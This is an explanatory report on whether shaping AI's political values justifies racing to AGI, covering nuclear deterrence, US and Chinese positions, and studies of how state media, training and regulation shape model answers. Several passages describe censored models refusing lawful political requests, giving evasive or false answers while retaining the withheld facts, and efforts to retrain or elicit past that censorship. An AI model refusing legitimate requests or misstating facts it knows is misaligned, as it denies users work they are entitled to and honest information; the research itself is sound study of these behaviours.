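# Shaping the values and rules of the AI future as a reason to race to AGI

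## What is left to win if nuclear deterrence holds

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. The leading American AI companies are trying to build it, the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to, and many people in Washington describe this as a race between the United States and China. A country or company is racing, rather than just competing hard, when the aim of reaching AGI before a rival drives its decisions on AI and makes it less cautious.

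One reason to race to AGI despite the drawbacks is that whoever gets there first could overpower everyone else militarily. Another is political: the winner's values would shape the systems that the rest of the world comes to use, its officials and companies would write the rules, and the arrangement might outlast everyone who made it. In this report, "the prize" means this power to shape the values, rules and institutions of a world with advanced AI, apart from any military victory.

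People usually make the military and political arguments for racing to AGI together, and the political argument depends partly on the military one. If the winner ruled the world by force, its values would prevail regardless of who led in exports or technical standards. Judging the political argument by itself therefore requires assuming that something prevents conquest, and nuclear weapons are the most plausible candidate.

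A state has a *second strike* if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. When two rivals both have one, they are in *mutual nuclear vulnerability*, meaning neither can conquer the other without being devastated itself. The opposite is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea of such an advantage took hold among American officials after ChatGPT's release in 2022, along with the beliefs that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly.

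*Value lock-in* is a state in which one set of values governs the future and is very unlikely ever to be replaced. It can happen without a decisive strategic advantage, since values might become entrenched through commerce and habit. A decisive strategic advantage also doesn't guarantee lock-in, because the dominant power might change its mind about what it wants.

### Goldstein and Salib's fork

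In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib start by granting most of the military case for racing to AGI. They imagine a country whose AI could do the work of tens of millions of first-rate weapons scientists, fly millions of drones as skilfully as ace pilots, and attack an enemy's computer defences with the ability of a hundred million Alan Turings. Such a country could probably win any conventional war, and it might be tempted to start one before its rivals caught up.

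The country that wins the race to AGI will not rule the world if its rivals can still destroy it with nuclear weapons when it attacks them. To remove that threat, AGI would have to disable the weapons before anyone fires them. The winner would then be, in effect, the only nuclear power and could demand tribute or annex territory, so every state that sees this coming has reason to do something desperate beforehand.

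It is unclear whether nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligent AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a fund that invests in chips, data centres and energy, has argued that superintelligent systems could find nuclear weapons with better sensors and destroy them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure. The bombs are 1940s technology and need no computer to explode, and the missiles can run on 1950s electronics. The American arsenal is spread across land, bombers and submarines, and nobody can hack the weapons directly because they are not on a network. Better sensors would help an attacker, but physics limits how much of a submarine's engine noise travels through churning seawater in usable form. However, an attacker might target the systems that carry launch orders instead of the weapons.

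Defenders would adapt too. The United States could spread launch authority beyond the president, so that one assassination would not paralyse it. More countries could build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. A weak state could even threaten to detonate, on its own soil, a hidden stockpile large enough to cause nuclear winter, which missile defence could not prevent. Goldstein and Salib regard these measures as extraordinarily dangerous because each raises the chance of an accidental or rogue launch.

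The argument that deterrence would hold rests on plausibility rather than proof, and its two proponents ask military and AI experts for something better. They name only the United States and Russia as able to destroy the planet today. Applying the argument to the American–Chinese contest requires assuming that China, too, keeps a force that would survive a first strike. That is a weaker requirement than being able to destroy the planet, but they do not examine it.

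Even if nuclear deterrence holds, it protects a country's interests only where its rivals believe the nuclear threat. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten American survival and no one expected the United States to risk its own cities over it. A country with AGI could therefore start proxy wars and win them, as long as it did not attack nuclear-armed states. Goldstein and Salib write that "losing the AI race means losing the power to police the globe". If the United States lost, its own territory would stay safe, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

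So if deterrence holds, the winner could not conquer a nuclear rival, but it could still coerce countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally ready to use them on their behalf. In those cases, the power to shape values and rules will be hard to separate from military power. Goldstein and Salib leave open what a leader in the race might gain without fighting, and the political case for racing has to rest on those gains. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum even hold that there is no true race unless a decisive advantage can be won.

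### The argument that remains

With conquest gone, the case for racing needs something like the following premises.

1. One country reaches AGI, or systems close to it, before its rivals, and stays ahead long enough for this to matter.
2. Its lead puts its political values into the systems.
3. Those systems spread to other countries, and so do the standards, market rules and treaties that grow up around them.
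4. The result lasts. (Permanent lock-in is the extreme case.)
5. The result is worth the risk that racing adds.

The first four are predictions and the fifth is a judgement about them. All five have to hold for the argument to work. Someone who gives each prediction a 70 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should give the four together about 24 percent. The predictions are surely not independent, because a longer lead would make the spread of systems more likely, so the combined chance at 70 percent each would be higher. Still, a person can find every step believable and doubt the argument as a whole.

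Advocates mostly argue defensively that if the United States does not lead, an authoritarian rival will, and the rival's values will spread and last. They seldom spell out that this argument requires their predictions about the leader's influence to hold for the rival too. If a Chinese lead would not spread Chinese values around the world for long, an American lead prevents much less than it seems to.

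### Who holds it

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made one of the bluntest versions of this argument in a Washington Post op-ed in July 2024. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) reports that he described two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies build a global AI that spreads the benefits; in the other, governments that do not share their values use AI to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He asked for tighter security to protect the lead, many more data centres and power plants, a policy on AI exports and foreign investment, and new bodies to set norms, citing the organisation that coordinates internet addresses as one example. He also quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will "become the ruler of the world", so his argument appeals to the prospect of conquest as well as to values.

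Altman's second premise is weak. He wrote that "democratic AI" was ahead because the American political system had empowered companies, entrepreneurs and academics to build. "Democratic" here describes where the AI was made. His argument requires that a model made in a democracy will favour democracy, but that does not follow from its origin.

OpenAI also stood to gain from most of what Altman asked for. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". By the summer of 2026 Altman's position had become less clear. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) places him on both sides of an industry dispute over how freely powerful AI should spread.

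The American government's version emphasises the size of the AI ecosystem rather than being first to AGI. The White House writes in the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". In its summary of the plan, it therefore wants American systems, computing hardware and standards adopted throughout the world. It also wants to turn today's advantage into "an enduring global alliance" while countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The White House calls for "leading open models founded on American values", on the ground that models anyone can download and modify could become global standards in parts of business and research. It also orders tests of Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship.

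This fits what some officials of the second Trump administration have said elsewhere. Transformer quotes one White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and another, David Sacks, defining victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". The AI stack is the chips, data centres, models and applications that an AI service depends on. Their race is mostly for customers. It depends on the third premise and needs only a mild form of the first, since a supplier can win a market with a product that is good enough.

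The fullest statement of this argument is *2028* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *2028* describes an ongoing contest over who will shape "the values, rules, and norms of an AI-enabled future", rather than a race that one side wins for good by crossing a finish line. The contest has four fronts: how capable each side's models are, how well each side uses them at home, whose AI stack the world economy runs on, and which countries stay politically stable through the upheaval. Anthropic considers capability the most important because it drives gains on the other three fronts.

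The paper describes two versions of 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules. Allies join the United States, and the larger coalition expands the market and American influence over norms, which increases the lead. According to the paper, this loop is why the result would last. In the bad version, China's models are only a few months behind, and much of the Global South adopts cheap Chinese data centres and "good enough" models.

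The second scenario sits awkwardly with the first premise. American models are still ahead in it, yet Anthropic's introduction to the paper describes it as a world in which authoritarian regimes shape the norms and rules. If so, a small lead isn't enough to shape them, and the side that trails by a few months can do so through price and distribution. The case for racing then depends on extending the lead to a year or two. Anthropic thinks this is feasible because of the American advantage in chips, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Yet it puts the American lead in models at only "several months" or more. It blames the narrower lead in models on smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

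Anthropic's paper also addresses the worry about caution, arguing that a neck-and-neck race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate, so a comfortable lead would be safer than a narrow one. That may be true once someone has such a lead, but trying to gain it may not be safe. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, describes a loop in which American restrictions drive China towards self-reliance, and Chinese advances then persuade Washington to restrict more and build faster.

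Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants Washington to restrict. Tang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, base their entire reply on this point, writing in a Chinese state newspaper that has interests of its own. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter on Chinese AI, instead criticizes the company's reasoning and likens its confidence to religious doctrine that no contrary evidence can change. The commercial motive is real and is a reason to check the figures, but it does not make the premises false.

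American technology companies don't agree on AI policy either. In the last week of July 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for spreading "personal superintelligence" widely to keep a few companies and governments from controlling the future. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked Washington to help create international tools for slowing development if AI begins to advance beyond human control.

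### The Chinese position

The Chinese government officially rejects the idea that anyone should win. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026), Mao was asked about a contest between the two countries and replied that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry". The position goes back at least to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which states that every country, whatever its size or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. The initiative opposes "drawing ideological lines" to hold others back and calls for suppliers of AI to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) names the United Nations as the main channel for making rules and backs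 the existing international standards bodies.

Xi Jinping made the most prominent statement of this position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and should not erode the diversity of civilisations. He objected to stretching the concept of national security to put one country's safety above that of others. He offered 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI application centres with regional blocs including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, had been established with its headquarters in Shanghai.

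This is closer to the American argument than the vocabulary suggests. Xi said that "we must shape the values of AI with humanity's common values", which assumes that someone can shape them, and a new organisation in Shanghai is a way to have a say over rules. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialists' comments on the speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and a way to move developing countries onto China's AI stack. She adds that similar Chinese efforts have not done especially well in the past. Johanna Costigan, another contributor, doubts that Beijing would put cultural diversity above its own political preferences, and suggests as a test Taiwan's project to build a language model on local data and in traditional characters.

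The two sides differ more plainly over AGI. Transformer points out that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention it. The five-year plan of March 2026 includes only a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Chinese planners compare AI to electricity or the steam engine, and a country with this view may compete hard for markets and committee seats without racing to AGI. But Beijing's view may be shifting. When Xi and Donald Trump met in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks officially named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

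### Drexel's three models

People who agree that AI's values are at stake often disagree, without noticing, about how the contest works. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) separates their assumptions. Bill Drexel is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. He wants the United States to win, which gives some extra weight to his doubts about the usual case for racing.

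Drexel's first model is *breakaway dominance*. One country masters AI well before the others, its power grows in every area, and its culture and institutions spread as a result, as British law and language spread with British steam power. This model depends almost entirely on premise 1 and assumes the next two follow automatically. Drexel thinks such a lead is unlikely because Chinese laboratories tend to trail American ones by only months, at a fraction of the cost, and the model requires a breakthrough that its owner can defend. He accepts that rapid self-improvement by an AI system might provide one, but reports growing scepticism about that even among bullish researchers.

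In the second model, *encoded values*, the contest is over which values developers build into the technology and how widely they sell it. The argument rests mainly on premises 2 and 3, and a technical lead helps but is not essential. China has a plan for encoding its values, since its regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". Drexel thinks the United States has mostly statements of principle, and that some of its products may weaken democracy more than they help it. He fears that cheap authoritarian AI will spread around the world by outselling slightly better American systems that have no clear values.

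Drexel's best example also counts against the model. American engineers built libertarian principles into the early internet through open protocols and a lack of central control, but China used the same technology for censorship and surveillance. Drexel concludes that values need constant effort to stay in place. One could equally conclude that whoever runs a system can override whoever designed it. That would weaken premise 4, and it would be a problem for Chinese exporters as much as American ones.

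In the third model, *emergent control regimes*, rivals gradually build rules and institutions around a dangerous technology because doing so suits them both. The model rests on the part of premise 3 about treaties and standards, and on premise 4, since institutions can outlive the circumstances that produced them. Premise 2 hardly matters here, because a treaty on autonomous weapons can bind states regardless of the views their chatbots express. Drexel's precedent is nuclear diplomacy. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 laid the groundwork for the International Atomic Energy Agency, made the United States look like the responsible superpower, and drew the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors for other countries. Drexel thinks America could do something similar with AI, given its allies and its record in technology diplomacy, but that few in Washington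 take the possibility seriously.

The dates in that precedent count against the view that a country needs a commanding lead before it can shape the rules. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted from 1945 to 1949, and Eisenhower gave his speech in 1953. The United States still had many more warheads than the Soviet Union, which may have helped it bargain, but it no longer had anything a rival could not build.

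## How political values get into an AI model

The second premise in the case for racing is that the leader's political values end up in the systems it builds. Whether they do depends on why a language model gives one answer to a political question rather than another. For example, in *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked several versions of one model "Is China an autocracy?" and got contradictory answers.

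Four things shape how a model answers a political question: the text it learns from, the later training that rewards some answers over others, the written rules behind that training, and the filters and instructions a company adds when offering the model to the public. The company that makes the model controls most but not all of this.

### Training data

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it copied from the public web. If a large share of that text about the Chinese government comes from the government itself, the model's answers about it will tend to sound like the government's.

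Waight and colleagues tried to measure that share. They collected 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers ran on instructions from the central government, and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought. They looked for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the total and 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of this wording had spread to other parts of the web.

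Nobody outside the big AI companies knows exactly what data their models were trained on. The researchers therefore gave OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of phrases typical of Chinese state media and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, which suggests those phrases were in their training data.

In the next experiment, which included the question about autocracy, the researchers trained Llama 2 on up to 64,000 more Chinese documents. Llama 2 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer, Meta, publishes the trained parameters so anyone can run and alter it. The original model answered that China was an autocratic country, as did a version trained on 64,000 random Chinese web documents. A version trained on the same number of government-scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country. A version trained on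 state-controlled news that the government had not scripted answered that China was not an autocracy and that its system was "a hybrid". Across 144 questions about China, 6,400 scripted articles were enough to make the model's answer more favourable than the original's almost 80 percent of the time.

Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect the same articles would have on a commercial model trained on much more text. Waight and colleagues repeated it with the newer Llama 3.1, but acknowledge that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

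Developers choose which text to collect and keep, but only from what others have published. Many newspapers in democracies now charge readers or block copying, while state media are usually free. The Chinese government therefore has some influence over American models without regulating them or needing a lead in AI.

### Post-training and filters

After learning from raw text, a model can continue almost any document but has no settled way of answering questions. *Post-training* gives it a character, rules to follow and things to refuse. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Another AI model can compare the answers instead, using written principles.

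A developer could reward a plain "yes" to the question about autocracy, an explanation of how political scientists classify governments and how Chinese officials respond, or the official formula. It could also train the model to decline. The developer writes the instructions for the people or models that compare answers, so a company, or a government that regulates it, has its most direct control at this stage. Earlier influences can survive, though. Waight and colleagues trained versions of Llama on extra Chinese documents, then gave every version ordinary English-language post-training, and the slant remained.

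A company that offers its model to the public through an app can add hidden instructions and separate programs that check questions and answers. xAI has acknowledged that such a change steered its Grok chatbot towards one political topic. The political scientists Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested several Chinese services by hand and found that some do more than block a single answer. On Baidu's Ernie Bot, certain questions triggered a suggestion to change the subject, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the user's history.

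Filters of this kind run on the company's own service, so they don't apply when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it elsewhere. That person can also try to retrain the model to remove the political values it learned in training.

### China's rules

China regulates each of these stages. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. Article 4 contains the "core socialist values" requirement that Drexel cites, and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Article 17 requires providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment before launch and to file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet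 regulator.

The Chinese Communist Party includes democracy among its twelve core socialist values. A Chinese developer therefore has an approved answer to the question about autocracy, and it is close to the answer Llama learned from the scripted articles.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee set out the test in detail in February 2024. A developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and show, on a random sample, that at least 90 percent of its model's answers are acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is asked. Another 500 questions, including some about China's political system and history, are ones the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it is asked. A developer therefore has to teach its model what to say about Chinese politics,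 because a model that refused every question on the subject would fail.

CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration by November 2025. Inspection continues after launch. Pan and Xu quote the regulator's account of a 2025 campaign in which the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved the filters that block political and pornographic content.

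### American rules and company documents

The United States has no comparable national law about the political content of models. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its model's hidden instructions, specifications or test results. A vendor that breaks the contract terms may have to pay for the removal of its model.

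The order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. A demand for neutrality that singles out one side's ideas is itself political. A company that sells the same model to everyone may also change it for everyone to keep a government contract. But an American company can turn down the contract and still sell to the public, whereas a Chinese company that fails the security assessment can't launch its service in China.

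American companies therefore write most of the rules themselves. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company rewrote the Spec around five values, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within both. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity, its mission, is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

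In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec with the old one and finds them philosophically similar. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI asked models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*). In the new one, it warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI cut passages on loving humanity and being curious, which it had classed as style guidance.

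Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, which Mowshowitz sees as a description of good character, whereas he sees the other document as a set of rules for action. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to treat political questions much as a judge or civil servant would, giving balanced information and generally keeping its own opinions on divisive issues to itself. Anthropic does take a political position on one matter, asking Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request.

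Under either document, a model should presumably answer the question about autocracy with evidence and say where people disagree. Letting each user weigh the evidence and decide is itself a political value, though it can look neutral from inside a liberal democracy, and a government that puts social stability first would reject it. This is the best argument that American models carry democratic values, but it depends on what two companies have chosen to write, and either can revise its document at any time. The documents are also statements of intent, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

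### What the models refuse

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones, from 2023 and 2025, on 145 questions about Chinese politics. Most of the questions covered subjects the Chinese government is known to censor, such as protests and dissidents. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time.

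One Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao.

On 30 questions that Pan and Xu judged less sensitive, the gap between the countries was much smaller, which suggests that Chinese models weren't simply worse or more cautious in general. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models and was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. Regulation could explain its low refusal rate, but ChatGLM is only one model, and the fact that it was developed at a university might explain the rate just as well.

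*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far. It used 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as drafting a statement or organising a petition. Only the place names and the word for the government changed, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Any difference in a model's refusals therefore has to come from the place. The ten models tested, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.6, refused the following shares of requests in English.

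| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models (one from each country) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user towards official channels instead. The American models also gave more cautious answers about China, perhaps because organising a petition there can put people in danger.

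The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved organising others than on whether it opposed the government. They refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people *in support* of the government, compared with 42 percent of requests that only criticised it. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern in Chinese internet censorship, where officials left much criticism up but removed posts that could lead people to act together. The models are less selective than the human censors, since they also refuse many requests that only criticise the government. They can distinguish such criticism from mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify requests instead of helping with them, three of the four Chinese models labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95 percent of the time.

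A broader comparison by the same researchers was inconclusive. They matched 58 harmful political requests, about subjects such as election manipulation and surveillance, with 58 equally harmful nonpolitical requests. The gap between the Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But randomly shuffling the country labels among the eight models produces an increase at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the increase disappears when GPT-4o and Gemini are left out.

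On ordinary material the difference can reverse, with DeepSeek refusing less often than an American model. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used content from Wikipedia and found that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the time, GPT-5 1.2 percent, and DeepSeek 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese. DeepSeek's refusals stood out on subjects such as freedom of speech in China. All this evidence suggests that restrictions are heavy on a narrow set of forbidden subjects and light elsewhere.

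### Slant, and the language of the question

A model can answer every question and still favor one political side. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested for this by comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The rates were lower than that multiple might suggest. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

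CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes the model as minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. In July 2026, CAISI assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. The key findings in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) include no result on party narratives.

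CAISI works for the US government, one of the competitors in the AI race. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented its DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI was looking for Chinese propaganda and had a reason to report it, but it found little in English, Spanish and Arabic.

The language of a question also affects how American models answer it. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, and had nine research assistants judge the answers without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75 percent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, the split was about even. With an AI model as the judge, the figure was 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus, and larger models showed a stronger effect than smaller ones from the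 same company. These models are old, but the researchers got similar results with the newest ones available when they published in 2026.

Whether a model refuses a request depends more on its maker's country than on the language of the request. Pan and Xu found that every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Refusal counts can also mislead because they miss evasive answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the extra refusals for requests about China fell by 42 percentage points, but only part of this fall was due to the Chinese models becoming more evasive. In Chinese, 23 percent of their answers steered the user elsewhere or hedged so heavily that they barely helped, compared with 2 percent in English.

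A model's general outlook is harder to measure than refusals or party slogans. The best-known attempt is Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues' *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), which asked a range of popular models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and analysed how favourable the descriptions were. The results differed between models from different regions, and between languages for the same model. The American models also differed significantly among themselves over progressive values, and the Chinese ones divided into an internationally focused group and a domestically focused one. The study now mainly has historical value, since companies have replaced the models it tested. Despite its title, it also couldn't show that the creators caused the differences, because models from different places differ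 in their training text as well as in their makers' aims.

### How much of this depends on a lead

The second premise is true only in a weaker form than the argument for racing requires. A developer's country affects what its models will discuss and help with, most clearly when the government makes this a condition of launch. But China's rules apply equally to a world-leading model and one that is a year behind. Being ahead doesn't change a model's values, though it may bring the model more users.

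An American lead would spread less definite values. They would be whatever the leading company had written into its own document, modified by training text the company did not write and perhaps by the wishes of federal buyers. Buyl and colleagues found differences among American models, which suggests that which company leads could matter too.

Customers' own governments can also influence a model's answers. Waight and colleagues tested OpenAI and Anthropic models on 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of a language's speakers. The less press freedom a country had, the more favorably the models tended to answer about its government when asked in the national language instead of English. This is only a correlation, but it fits the experiments on Chinese state media. A government that controls most of what people write in its language may get flattering answers from an American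 model without building its own.

The strongest evidence for the premise is in the middle column of the table above. The Chinese models refused 24 percent of requests for help with lawful politics in a foreign democracy, while the American models refused none. Users outside China might care about that, even if they care little about how a model handles petitions in Shanghai. If AI systems come to do most of the drafting and organising in political life, such a refusal rate would matter more than any opinion a chatbot expresses about Xi Jinping. However, the figure comes from four models answering in English, and the two small open-weight models, one of them American, refused almost as often.

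## What happens to those values once others use the model

For a country's values to spread through its AI, they have to stay in the model after other people obtain it, and they have to have some effect on its users. R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-documented test of whether a model's values stay in place. DeepSeek published R1's weights in early 2025, and within weeks an American company had tried to train the model's censorship out.

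### Retraining DeepSeek R1

The original R1 usually worked through a question in writing before it answered, but it skipped this step on forbidden subjects. When asked about Taiwan's independence movement, it went straight to a paragraph about China's "sacred territory". In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored, leaving out any that three American models treated as unsafe. R1 refused outright on fewer than 3 percent of them. On the rest it gave a stock answer favourable to China, even when people ran it on their own computers.

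Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, its retrained version of DeepSeek R1, in February 2025. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects, gathered 40,000 user questions in several languages that had triggered censored answers, and collected factual answers to train on. Perplexity did not disclose where these factual answers came from. The model's download page, *R1 1776*, reports a test on more than 1,000 examples, in which people and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers. Perplexity calls the model fully "uncensored" and says it reasons as well as the original.

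Outside tests by Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in R1 1776's answers to all 10,030 of their questions, but suggested that it was less accurate than the original R1. They compared the two models' answers to 600 of the questions, using a technique they had found to get the original to answer. Two OpenAI models acted as judges and rated the original more accurate 58 and 62.5 percent of the time. In one answer, R1 1776 falsely said both that the dissident Qin Yongmin was a student leader of the Tiananmen protests and that he co-wrote Charter 08, a 2008 democracy manifesto. The researchers were promoting their own technique over Perplexity's, and AI judges make mistakes, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The more interesting result is that the original R1 still had the facts it had been trained to withhold.

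Other Chinese open-weight models have them too. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen models on 90 questions about subjects such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones. Training them to be honest about unrelated subjects made them more truthful about these too, but no method the researchers tried removed every falsehood.

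R1 1776 also kept some of its censorship. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese state media, tried the free version soon after its release. It reported more nuanced answers in English but largely unaltered ones in Chinese, including the claim that Taiwan "has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times" (*Rehabilitating DeepSeek*, 2025).

Part of the explanation may be a side effect of compression. Companies often store a model's parameters as less precise numbers so that it costs less to run. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with and without compression. The compressed copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the uncompressed one refused none. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's live service had been running the compressed copy,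 and Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Compression can't fully explain the difference between languages, because it brought the refusals back in English too.

A retrained model can also pass a test for refusals while still giving slanted answers. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared nine open-weight models and found that slanted answers were far more common than refusals.

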